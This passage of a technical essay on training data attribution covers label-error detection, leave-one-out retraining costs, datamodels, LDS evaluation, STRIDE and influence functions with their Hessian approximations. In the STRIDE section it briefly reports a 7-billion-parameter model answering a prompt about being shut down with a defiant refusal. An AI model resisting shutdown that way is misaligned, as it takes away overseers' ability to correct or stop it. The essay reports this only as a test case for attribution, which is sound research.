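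Errors that follow a consistent pattern are even harder to find. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven student volunteers check all 400,000 pages of a collection of scanned business documents, which took about two years. Around 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Larson and Leach also ran confident learning with eleven models on the 40,000 test pages, where 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Between 40% and 57% of the flags were correct, but they caught only 10% to 23% of the bad labels. The most accurate model found the fewest.

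The collection's creators never published definitions of its categories, and the same mistakes recur throughout. Nearly a third of the pages labelled "letter" have a wrong label, and most of those the reviewers could relabel are memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to label such memos as letters, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels. Using a model that wasn't trained on the page does not help, because it was trained on other pages with the same mistake.

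The worst result comes from photographs of skin disease. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from medically trained crowd workers on 16,577 photographs covering 114 diagnoses, and concluded that 32% of the labels were clearly wrong. Given one wrong label and one right one, confident learning ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The best method did so 58% of the time. The crowd's judgements, which were used to score the methods, are themselves uncertain, since dermatologists who checked a sample agreed with only 67% of the judgements about labels. Even so, a clinic that used these rankings to decide which labels to check would have gained little over picking photographs at random.

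### Text without labels

These methods all compare a prediction with a label, and confident learning needs a given label for every item. Most of the text that language models learn from has no labels. The nearest substitute is the next word, which a language model is trained to predict. But thousands of words could correctly follow "Yesterday I met", whereas a photograph usually has one right label. A model might give the actual word a low probability because it is a typing error, an unusual surname or part of a fact that is new to the model. A falsehood that many websites repeat would get a high probability, much like the memos labelled "letter".

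Surprise is also a poor guide to which examples do harm. Kaplan and colleagues' models forgot older facts because they were trained on accurate answers they could not produce beforehand. Anything else worth teaching a model is also something it cannot yet produce, so a search for surprising examples would flag useful ones too.

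## Why not retrain without the point?

Neither a reader nor a model's own errors can show whether a point is harmful, but retraining the model without the point can. The resulting change is the point's leave-one-out effect:

d(z) = U(D without z) − U(D)

As before, U is a score that is higher for better models, so a harmful point has a positive effect.

Measuring every point's effect takes one training run per point, plus one on the full dataset for comparison. This is feasible for a small model. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in 17 seconds on a single chip. Training on all the images would take about twice as long, so the 50,001 runs would take about 20 days on one chip. DeepSeek's 32 billion documents of 1,000 tokens would need 32 billion runs, each taking about as much compute as training the original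 model.

Even where training is cheap, one run per point is not enough.

### How many runs does one point need?

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Even a small change in order can alter an example's estimated influence. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two pictures of a 1. Standard methods for estimating influence gave one of these pictures a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

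Suppose that the measure varies between runs with standard deviation s, and that removing a point changes its average by d. A researcher trains R models with the point and R without it, then compares the two averages. The difference between them has a standard error of s√(2/R). For the true effect to equal two standard errors,

d = 2s√(2/R), which gives R = 8(s/d)².

If d is as large as s, 8 runs on each side are enough. If d is a tenth of s, each side needs 800 runs, and if it is a hundredth of s, each side needs 80,000. Even with that many runs, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors half the time. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation (2022)* gives the same rule, that halving the error takes four times as many models.

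The runs on the full dataset can serve as the comparison for every point, but each point needs its own set of runs with that point removed. For CIFAR-10, 80,000 runs for each of 50,000 images is 4 billion runs, which would take about 4,300 years on one chip. Even if no image had any effect, about 1,100 would look harmful by at least two standard errors by chance.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) give an idea of how large s is in practice. They trained classifiers on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images each), 40 times on each half, and recorded how confidently each model recognised various test images. For the median test image, the variance caused by training randomness was 3.43 times the variance caused by using a different half of the data.

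If the effects of single points add up, their typical size follows from this ratio. A random half includes each point with probability ½, so the variance between halves is about n/4 times the average squared effect of one point, where n is the number of points. If λ is the measured ratio, then (s/d)² = λn/4, and each side needs 8 × λn/4 = 2λn runs.

| Training data | Points | λ | Runs on each side for a typical point |
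|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 3.43 | 343,000 |
| QNLI (questions paired with sentences) | 50,000 | 0.19 | 19,000 |
| WikiText-2 (passages from Wikipedia) | 4,656 | 0.39 | 3,600 |

These are rough figures. A few points have much larger effects than the typical one and need fewer runs, while most have smaller effects and need more. The ratio is probably lower for the two text datasets because those models started every run from the same pretrained parameters, which reduced the random variation between runs.

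### One model or the average model?

A researcher can remove the randomness by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. One run with the point and one without it then give an exact difference, but only for those starting parameters and that order.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain why with a standard piece of statistics. Let f(D) be the output of a model trained on dataset D, let f̂(D) be a prediction of that output, and let E stand for the average over training randomness. Then

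E[(f̂(D) − f(D))²] = (f̂(D) − E[f(D)])² + E[(f(D) − E[f(D)])²].

The left side is the average squared error of the prediction. On the right, the reducible error measures how far the prediction is from the average model, and a better method can lower it. The irreducible error measures how far individual models are from their average, and no method that looks only at the data can lower it.

For example, suppose models have an average loss of 0.52 on a test question, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, and a method predicts 0.50. The reducible error is 0.02² = 0.0004 and the irreducible error is 0.10² = 0.01. The typical error is the square root of their sum, 0.102. A perfect prediction of the average would only reduce this to 0.100.

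Fixing the random choices in training makes the irreducible error zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call this setting single-model attribution, and their algorithm MAGIC estimates, without retraining, the effect of removing a point. They give the removed point a weight of zero, so every other point keeps its place in the training order.

Whether to measure a point's effect on one model or its average effect across training runs depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a released chatbot lies needs the effect on that model. A developer who plans to delete bad data and train a new model needs the average effect, because the new run will have a different random start. A point that damaged the released model might have no effect on average, in which case deleting it would not help the new one. Averaging single-model effects over many random starts gives the average effect, but this again requires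 many runs.

### Effects on the spread

Averaging can also miss part of a point's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from the models that a dataset could produce. Removing a point changes the odds of drawing each model. This may change the average output, how much the outputs vary between runs, or both.

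They show this on a small artificial problem in which networks fit a curve to a set of points. Removing one point moved the average prediction at a chosen position more than removing any other. Removing the point next to it moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. This second point is unimportant by the usual definition, but a developer who can train only once has good reason to keep it. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, they picked out examples whose removal they predicted would make the outputs less variable without moving the average much, and retraining confirmed this.

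Panda and colleagues give an example in which the average effect of removing a training point doesn't show which of two points is worse. Removing point A always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing point B raises it by 1 percentage point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average effect is the same. A developer who trains only once should remove A, because removing B will probably make no difference, but one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove B.

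They score a point by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it. If removing the point shifts the average but doesn't change the spread, and the outputs follow a bell curve, this score is d/s, the ratio that determines the number of runs. Measuring the score directly would take hundreds of retrainings with and without the point, so they estimate it from gradients recorded during a single run.

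Training randomness also makes it hard to judge methods that try to predict leave-one-out effects. Earlier researchers found that the predictions of influence functions matched retraining results poorly, and some concluded that the method had failed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that "leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They argue that if each measured effect is mostly chance, even perfect predictions would match the measurements poorly. This is a fair objection to tests with few runs per point, but it doesn't show that the predictions are right.

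### Points that hide each other

Suppose a bad record lowers a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points whether it appears once or twice, so removing one of two copies doesn't change the accuracy. Two documents can also do harm only in combination. One might say that a company makes a certain drug, and the other that the drug is poisonous. The model might learn to call the company a poisoner only if it trains on both. The table gives the accuracy in each case, assuming that learning this false claim also lowers accuracy by 5 points.

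| Still in the training data | Two copies of one bad record | Two records that do harm only together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85% | 85% |
| One | 85% | 90% |
| Neither | 90% | 90% |

Each of the two copies has a leave-one-out effect of 0, yet removing both raises accuracy by 5 points. The two records that work together each have an effect of 5 points, but removing both raises accuracy by only 5, not 10. Adding up single effects can therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of removing records together.

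Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but similar items can also substitute for one another. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photo of a plane against a blue sky. If the training data contains many such photos, removing any one of them hardly affects how well the model recognises the plane, even if together they matter a great deal.

Their experiments show how strongly a small group of training images can affect a model. For about half of CIFAR-10's test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the data, made models get the image wrong on average. Mislabelling had an even stronger effect, as changing the labels of 35 chosen training images was enough for half of the test images. Retraining could not find such groups by brute force, because 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs and far more groups of 35.

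### Learning from random subsets

Ilyas and colleagues found their groups by training many models on random parts of the dataset. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's output on one chosen test image from the list of training points it saw:

g(S) = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over all points i in S

They call this a datamodel. S is the subset used for training, and the weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of point i. The output they predicted was the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class.

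This uses training runs much more efficiently than leaving out one point at a time. With random halves, each point is in half of the runs, so every run helps to estimate every weight. The same runs also work for all the test images. Ilyas and colleagues still had to train 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, and nearly four million in total across two datasets and several subset sizes.

By the rough estimate above, a typical CIFAR-10 image would need more runs than that. Ilyas and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that each prediction depends on relatively few training images. They chose the weights to minimise

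the average of (g(S) − actual output)² + a constant × the sum of |wᵢ|,

where the added penalty pushes a weight to zero unless the runs give good evidence for it. Without the penalty, fitting to 300,000 models gave worse predictions than fitting to 10,000 models with it.

The datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of models trained on new random halves. When the researchers removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the correlation was 0.96. Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for why adding up fixed weights should work so well for something as complicated as training a deep network.

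Random subsets also expose some duplicates, because both copies are sometimes missing at once. A copy of the bad record that lowers accuracy by 5 points makes a difference only when no other copy is present. With two copies and random halves of the data, the other copy is absent half the time, so each copy gets a weight of −2.5, and the weights correctly add up to −5. With ten copies, the other nine are all absent only once in 512 times, so each copy gets a weight of about −0.01 and is hidden again.

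Smaller subsets make larger groups of copies easier to notice. With ten copies and subsets that each contain a tenth of the data, the other nine copies are all absent 39% of the time, and each copy's weight is about −1.9. A reviewer would notice weights of that size, although the ten add up to −19, nearly four times the true effect. But when the model recognises an unusual image because of only a few training images, most small subsets lack those few, and the fit tends to spread the credit over many unrelated images.

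A formula that adds up fixed weights cannot be right for one copy and ten copies at once. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use products instead. Let xⱼ be 1 if copy j is in the training data and 0 if it is not. For k copies, the harm is

5 × [1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ)],

which is 0 if every copy is absent and 5 if any is present. Writing this out as separate terms for single copies, pairs, triples and so on takes 1,023 terms when k is 10, but as a product it is short. Heidari and colleagues fit formulas built from a few such products to the results of training on random subsets.

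They tested the idea on an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, some of which taught the same thing. After 1,024 training runs, a linear datamodel explained 33% of the variation between subsets, while the best product-based version explained 93%. With half as many runs, their versions still beat all the alternatives they tried. But the task was designed to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a language model on facts about sport and music, the share explained rose only from 58% to 67%. Scoring 24 groups is also much easier than scoring 50,000 separate images, and a low score for a group does not identify the bad item in it.

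### The linear datamodeling score

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) note that accurate datamodels can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Researchers have therefore developed many ways to estimate each point's contribution that need less computation. Checking these estimates by testing single points would take too many runs, so Park and colleagues proposed testing random subsets.

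Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, typically half the data each, and train a model on each subset. For a chosen test example, they record each model's output. The method under test predicts that output by adding up its scores for the points in the subset. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over many test examples. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order every time, while random scores would average 0. With four subsets, a method that swapped the middle two would score 0.8.

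Between 100 and 500 trained models are usually enough, because removing half of the data has a much larger effect than removing one point. For the same reason, a good LDS is only indirect evidence that a method can find a single bad point. Each subset contains thousands of points, so a method can rank subsets well while being badly wrong about a few points. The score also depends only on the order of the predictions, so overstating every effect tenfold would not change it. And as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, it tests predictions of the average output, not of its spread.

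Training randomness lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Vary and colleagues show that if researchers train R models on each subset and average them, the ordinary correlation shrinks by a factor of

1 / √(1 + λ/R).

At the CIFAR-10 value of λ, 3.43, perfect predictions would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five runs, a common choice. Rank correlations are slightly lower. Published scores therefore understate how well the methods predict, by an amount that depends on the dataset and the number of runs.

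Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least two models on each subset, using the differences between them to estimate the noise, and removing its effect from the score. They needed between a fifth and a half as many runs to match conventional scores based on five runs per subset. They also found that the usual formula for rank correlation is biased when there are few subsets. With this bias corrected, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score on CIFAR-10 as 96 had before. Both corrections reduce the training needed to evaluate a method, but they don't improve the method.

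The compute needed for retraining still limits what researchers can learn about language models. *GRASP (2026)* estimates how groups of documents affect a language model's main training. Its retraining tests use models with only 50 million parameters, because every subset needs a newly trained model. The researchers repeated the training three times on 30 of the subsets and found that training randomness did not explain their method's lead over others.

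### Replacing the training runs

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) also learns from random subsets, but avoids training a new model on each one. Instead, it trains a small add-on for each subset, called a steering operator, and attaches it to a finished language model without changing the model's parameters. The add-on uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, to adjust its predictions of the next token. The training aims to improve the model's predictions on documents in the subset while changing its predictions on other documents as little as possible. The add-on is meant to imitate the effect of extra training on that subset.

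To find out which documents influenced an answer, the researchers switch on the add-ons one at a time and measure how much each changes the model's loss on that answer. They then look for document scores that explain the resulting numbers, one per subset, with as few nonzero scores as possible. The approach resembles pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from many people and identifies who is infected by seeing which mixtures test positive.

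The method needs few subsets if only a few documents matter. If k documents out of n have an effect, the number of subsets needed grows roughly as k × ln(n/k). In the largest case that Dagli and colleagues consider, n is 11.4 million. If about 50 of those documents matter, the formula gives about 617 subsets. They used 1,000.

They tested STRIDE on four language models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters, comparing its predictions with the results of training on 256 subsets. Its LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18, higher than any other method they tried. The next-best method scored between 0.14 and 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow to finish on the largest, where STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one chip. A simple method that compares the words in each document with those in the answer, and ignores the model, scored between 0.08 and 0.10.

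A correlation of 0.17 is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how the subsets rank. Training randomness may explain part of the shortfall, but STRIDE also depends on two assumptions that could fail. One is that only a few documents matter to each answer, which would be wrong for a habit the model picked up from thousands of pages. The other is that the effect of a group of documents equals the sum of their individual effects, which is false for duplicates.

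The weak correlation also makes individual results hard to trust. Dagli and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model the opening of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and the model continued with a defiant refusal. The training document that STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice to US government contractors about what to do during a government shutdown. The shared word makes the link plausible, but nobody retrained the model without that document to see whether it would still refuse.

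## Can influence functions predict the effect?

An influence function needs only one trained model, whereas datamodels and STRIDE have to learn from many random subsets of the data. The influence function uses calculus to work out how the model's parameters would shift if one training point counted slightly more or less, then extends the result to removing the point. The method works well for simple models, but researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether it works for deep networks.

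### From a small weight to a formula

Write R(θ) for the average training loss, θ̂ for the parameters that minimise it, and ∇ for the gradient. Koh and Liang start by giving one training point z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters then move to a new position, θ̂(ε), which minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Every point already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which means that

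∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

H is the Hessian of the training loss, a square table with a row and a column for each parameter. Each entry says how fast the slope in one parameter changes as another parameter moves, so the whole table describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. H⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying by the step of −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters when z is absent:

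change in θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The last step turns this into a change in the loss on a validation example v, by multiplying each parameter's change by the slope of v's loss in that parameter and adding up the results:

change in loss on v ≈ (1/n) ∇L(v, θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

If the result is negative, then by this estimate z is harmful, because the model would do better on v without it. For a whole validation set, the calculation uses the average gradient over the set instead of the gradient of v.

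Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of how much the other training points resist the removal of z. If moving the parameters in some direction barely raises the loss on the other points, z can have a large effect in that direction. Leaving the Hessian out can give badly wrong answers. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7 when influence was calculated without the Hessian. With the Hessian included, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful.

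### A five-number example

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and learns from the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with a loss of ½(x − θ)² on each number x. The best θ is the mean, which is 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, so θ changes by −1.5.

To get the influence estimate, take the slope of the loss on the 10, which is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The curvature of every point's loss is 1, so H is 1, and the estimate is

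(1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2.

The influence estimate has the right sign but is 20% too small. The formula divides −6 by 5 because all five points contribute to the curvature, but only four remain after the removal, so the actual change is −6 ÷ 4 = −1.5. Statisticians call a point's share of the curvature its leverage, which here is 1/5. Dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage corrects it: −1.2 ÷ 0.8 = −1.5.

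In ordinary linear regression, the leverages of the training points add up to the number of parameters. A model with 10 parameters and 50,000 training points has an average leverage of 0.0002, so the influence estimate for a typical point is very close to the true change. With 500 parameters and 1,000 points, the average leverage is 0.5, and the estimate for a typical point is only half the true change.

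Predicting the change in loss can add a second error. If the validation example is the number 3, the loss on it is 0.5 before the removal. The slope of the loss at θ = 4 is 1, so the formula predicts a change of 1 × (−1.2) = −1.2. This would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The actual change is −0.375. The formula assumes the slope stays at 1, but the loss flattens out as θ approaches 3. The formula still correctly shows that the 10 is harmful.

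### Newton steps and rescaling

The correction for leverage works because it replaces the curvature of the full dataset with the curvature of the points that remain. The Newton step, which statisticians have used for this purpose since 1981, does the same for any group of removed points. It multiplies the sum of the removed points' gradients by the inverse Hessian of the remaining points. When the loss is quadratic, as in the example, the result is exact.

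The drawback is that every new group needs a new inverse. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid this by taking a Newton step for each point on its own and adding the steps together for a group. For logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes or no from a weighted sum of the inputs, they only have to divide each influence estimate by 1 − h, where

h = p(1 − p) × (x · H⁻¹x).

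Here x is the point's list of inputs, p is the probability the model predicts for it, and H is the Hessian of the summed loss.

Removing both the 4 and the 10 from the five numbers lowers the mean from 4 to 2, a change of −2. The slope of the loss on the 4 is zero, so the estimates for the pair are the same as for the 10 alone: −1.2 from the influence function and −1.5 after rescaling. The Newton step divides −6 by 3, the number of points that remain, and gets the correct change of −2.

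Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the three methods on five classification tasks involving images, emails and sounds. The datasets had 1,600 to 9,600 training points, and the models had roughly 500 to 3,300 parameters. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the points, refitted the model and compared the result with each method's prediction. Plain influence functions usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version stayed close to both the Newton step and the actual effect. The rescaled version's advantage over plain influence functions was large when there were few points per parameter and disappeared when a strong penalty kept the parameters small.

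They also prove a limit on how far the rescaled estimate can be from the Newton step. The limit grows with the square of the number of points removed, and it is small only if different points affect the model in nearly unrelated ways. Duplicates affect the model in the same way, so the guarantee is weakest for groups of similar bad records.

A second paper by the same researchers, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2026), compares the Newton step with full refitting. Earlier proofs of the Newton step's accuracy required the loss to curve strongly everywhere, but Rubinstein and Hopkins require this only near the step. For logistic regression on normally distributed data with n points and d parameters, they find that after removing one random point, the Newton step's error is about d/n² and the influence function's is about d^1.5/n², ignoring constants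 and logarithms. With 100 parameters, this makes the Newton step about ten times as accurate. These results require a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which deep networks do not have.

### What goes wrong in a deep network

The derivation depends on four assumptions, and deep networks usually break all of them.

The influence function formula assumes that there is one best set of parameters. A deep network has many sets that fit the data about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the random initialization. The formula describes a small change to the current parameters, but retraining from scratch may produce a very different set.

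It also assumes that training has reached the minimum, where the gradient is zero. Developers normally stop earlier, to save money or to avoid overfitting.

Influence functions require the Hessian to have an inverse and the loss to curve upwards in every direction. A network with more parameters than training points has many directions in which the loss is flat, and the calculation is undefined there because it divides by a curvature of zero. The loss may also curve downwards in other directions.

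Finally, removing a point has to be a small change. Otherwise, a straight-line estimate can be far off, as in the example with the five numbers.

The usual way to keep the Hessian's inverse from becoming too large is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. If λ is 0.01, the inverse of a curvature of 1 falls only from 1 to 0.99, while the inverse of a nearly flat curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99. Damping therefore stops a few flat directions from dominating the score. But as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes, when λ becomes very large, the score turns into plain gradient similarity, the version without the Hessian.

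### The fragility debate

In 2017, Koh and Liang checked their influence estimates against retraining. They began with logistic regression, where the theory applies, on 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tests a small image network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps and its Hessian had no usable inverse, so the paper adds a damping term of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss on a test image was 0.86. The paper measures the actual changes by removing each image in turn and training the already trained network for another 30,000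 steps, rather than retraining from random parameters.

Koh and Liang also used the method to look for wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, then ranked the emails by self-influence, the estimated effect of training on an email on the model's loss on that same email. Checking the highest-ranked emails first found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss. The model was again logistic regression, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks.

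Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison with larger networks. They trained all the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. For each network, they chose a test image, took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it, and continued training without each of them in turn. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss. The number in a network's name is its number of layers.

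| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

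The estimates were good for the smallest network and poor for the largest. Small differences in the table mean little, because two unrelated rankings of 40 training images would have a correlation above 0.16 or below −0.16 about a third of the time.

Weight decay also mattered. On the Iris dataset, which has measurements of 150 flowers, the correlation for a tiny network was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both of the test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the comparison was unreliable there. When they trained the ImageNet model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

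Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, blamed the checking procedure for at least part of the failure. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starts and found no statistically significant effect of the network's depth or width, both of which Basu and colleagues had called important. On the digits, the test loss rose sharply during the continued training, a sign that the network had left the minimum where the influence function was computed. However, the failure persisted in their own experiments, where the correlations also fell steeply in larger networks.

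### Which change does the estimate describe?

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start:** the influence function describes a move from the finished parameters, while retraining begins from the original random ones.
- **Proximity:** damping penalises moving far from the finished parameters.
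- **Non-convergence:** if training stopped early, retraining for longer changes the model even when no point is missing.
- **Linearisation:** the formula uses a straight line where the true response is curved.
- **Solver error:** for large models, software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

The five parts of the mismatch were measured in models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. For logistic regression, all five were tiny. For neural networks, the warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the mismatch, while linearisation and solver error were usually at least ten times smaller.

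Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining, and estimate it well. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it directly, a researcher starts from the finished parameters θ̂ and minimises

the average of Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from θ̂)².

Dᵢ is a penalty for changing the finished model's prediction on training point i. The middle term removes weight from z, and the last term is the damping. Together, the terms describe how the finished model would change if z had less weight but the model's parameters and predictions otherwise stayed as close as possible to their present values.

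The next table compares influence estimates with three measured changes in the test loss, again as rank correlations. Bae and colleagues trained each network on a tenth of the digits and removed 20 random training images, one at a time.

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Training continued from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
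| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates had almost no relation to the results of retraining from scratch. The noise that Mlodozeniec and colleagues pointed out may explain some of this mismatch, but it would not explain why the estimates matched a different target so well.

Bae and colleagues say their response function is good enough for many purposes, including finding mislabelled examples. That seems reasonable for investigating a released model, because the function describes that model. The function is a weaker basis for deleting data before a new training run, because nothing constrains the new model to keep the old one's predictions.

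### Making the calculation affordable

A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take four million terabytes, and inverting it would take around 10²⁷ operations.

Koh and Liang avoided storing the Hessian. Software can multiply it by a list of numbers without writing it out, using about as much computation as a gradient takes. A procedure called LiSSA approximates H⁻¹∇L(v, θ̂) by repeating this multiplication many times on randomly chosen training points. After that, each training point requires only its own gradient and one more multiplication. But Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA often takes thousands of rounds to become accurate, and it has to start again for every new v.

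EK-FAC builds a simplified Hessian once and reuses it. Researchers have used it on language models with up to 50 billion parameters. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) separates the simplifications and explains what each one discards.

EK-FAC starts with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. This removes the negative curvature that makes the Hessian hard to invert. Ignoring the network's own curvature matters less once the model fits its training data well.

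Next, it zeroes every entry that links parameters in different layers, so that software can invert each layer's block separately. This treats a change in one layer as having no effect on how the others should adjust.

Even one layer's block is too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the product of two numbers, the signal entering the layer and the error signal coming back from its output. An approximation called K-FAC treats these signals as statistically independent, so that two tables of a million entries each can replace the trillion. It ignores any connection between the signals, such as a kind of input that produces both strong activity and large errors.

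The two tables give a set of directions and an amount of curvature along each. The eigenvalue correction, which is the E in EK-FAC, keeps those directions but replaces each amount with the measured size of the gradients along that direction. Zhu and Cangelosi assume that the directions are right when they analyze EK-FAC's error, but Hong and colleagues found that the directions differ more from the true ones as networks get deeper.

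Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, saves computation by shrinking the gradients. It treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. It then compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand random mixtures of them, which roughly preserve how similar two gradients are. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert has about 17 million entries, which one computer can handle easily.

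Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, write the score, leaving out the compression, as

φ(v) · K⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p).

Here φ is the gradient of the model's output, K is a matrix that takes the place of the Hessian, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct label of z. The last factor makes the score small for training points the model already fits confidently. Wang and colleagues show that this is essentially an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix. TRAK therefore ignores the network's own curvature, as EK-FAC does, and its compression also loses some detail. Unlike EK-FAC, it keeps links between layers. It also averages over several trained models, so its scores depend less on the randomness of a single training run.

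Park and colleagues applied TRAK to image classifiers, language models and a model that matches images to text. They acknowledge that TRAK works only as well as the linear approximation it relies on.

### Does a more accurate Hessian help?

If influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate, a more accurate Hessian might not give better predictions. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They used 1,617 training images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random starts for each half. Averaging over so many runs removes most of the training randomness that made the earlier comparisons hard to interpret.

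Influence functions ranked random subsets better, as measured by the LDS, when they used a more accurate Hessian. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the version without links between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Deeper networks had lower scores with every method, which supports Basu and colleagues' finding about depth.

The table divides the total loss of LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC among the simplifications, for a network with eight layers.

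| Simplification | After 10 passes through the data | After 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the network's own curvature | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Replacing each block with EK-FAC's version | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Leaving out the eigenvalue correction | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, the most damaging simplification is using the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, even though this accounts for less than 4% of the error in the approximated Hessian. After 1,000 passes, dropping the links between layers does the most damage. By then the methods' scores were also closer together, so there was less to gain from a better approximation.

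It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, which have a different design and are much larger. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and checked whether influence functions identified the sentences that had taught the model a fact or a rule of grammar. The evidence for the eigenvalue correction comes from networks that read 64-pixel images, and the correction gave no clear improvement in these language-model tests, so they used K-FAC without it. They compressed the gradients first and measured something other than LDS, so the two results don't directly conflict.

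### Settings that nobody can check cheaply

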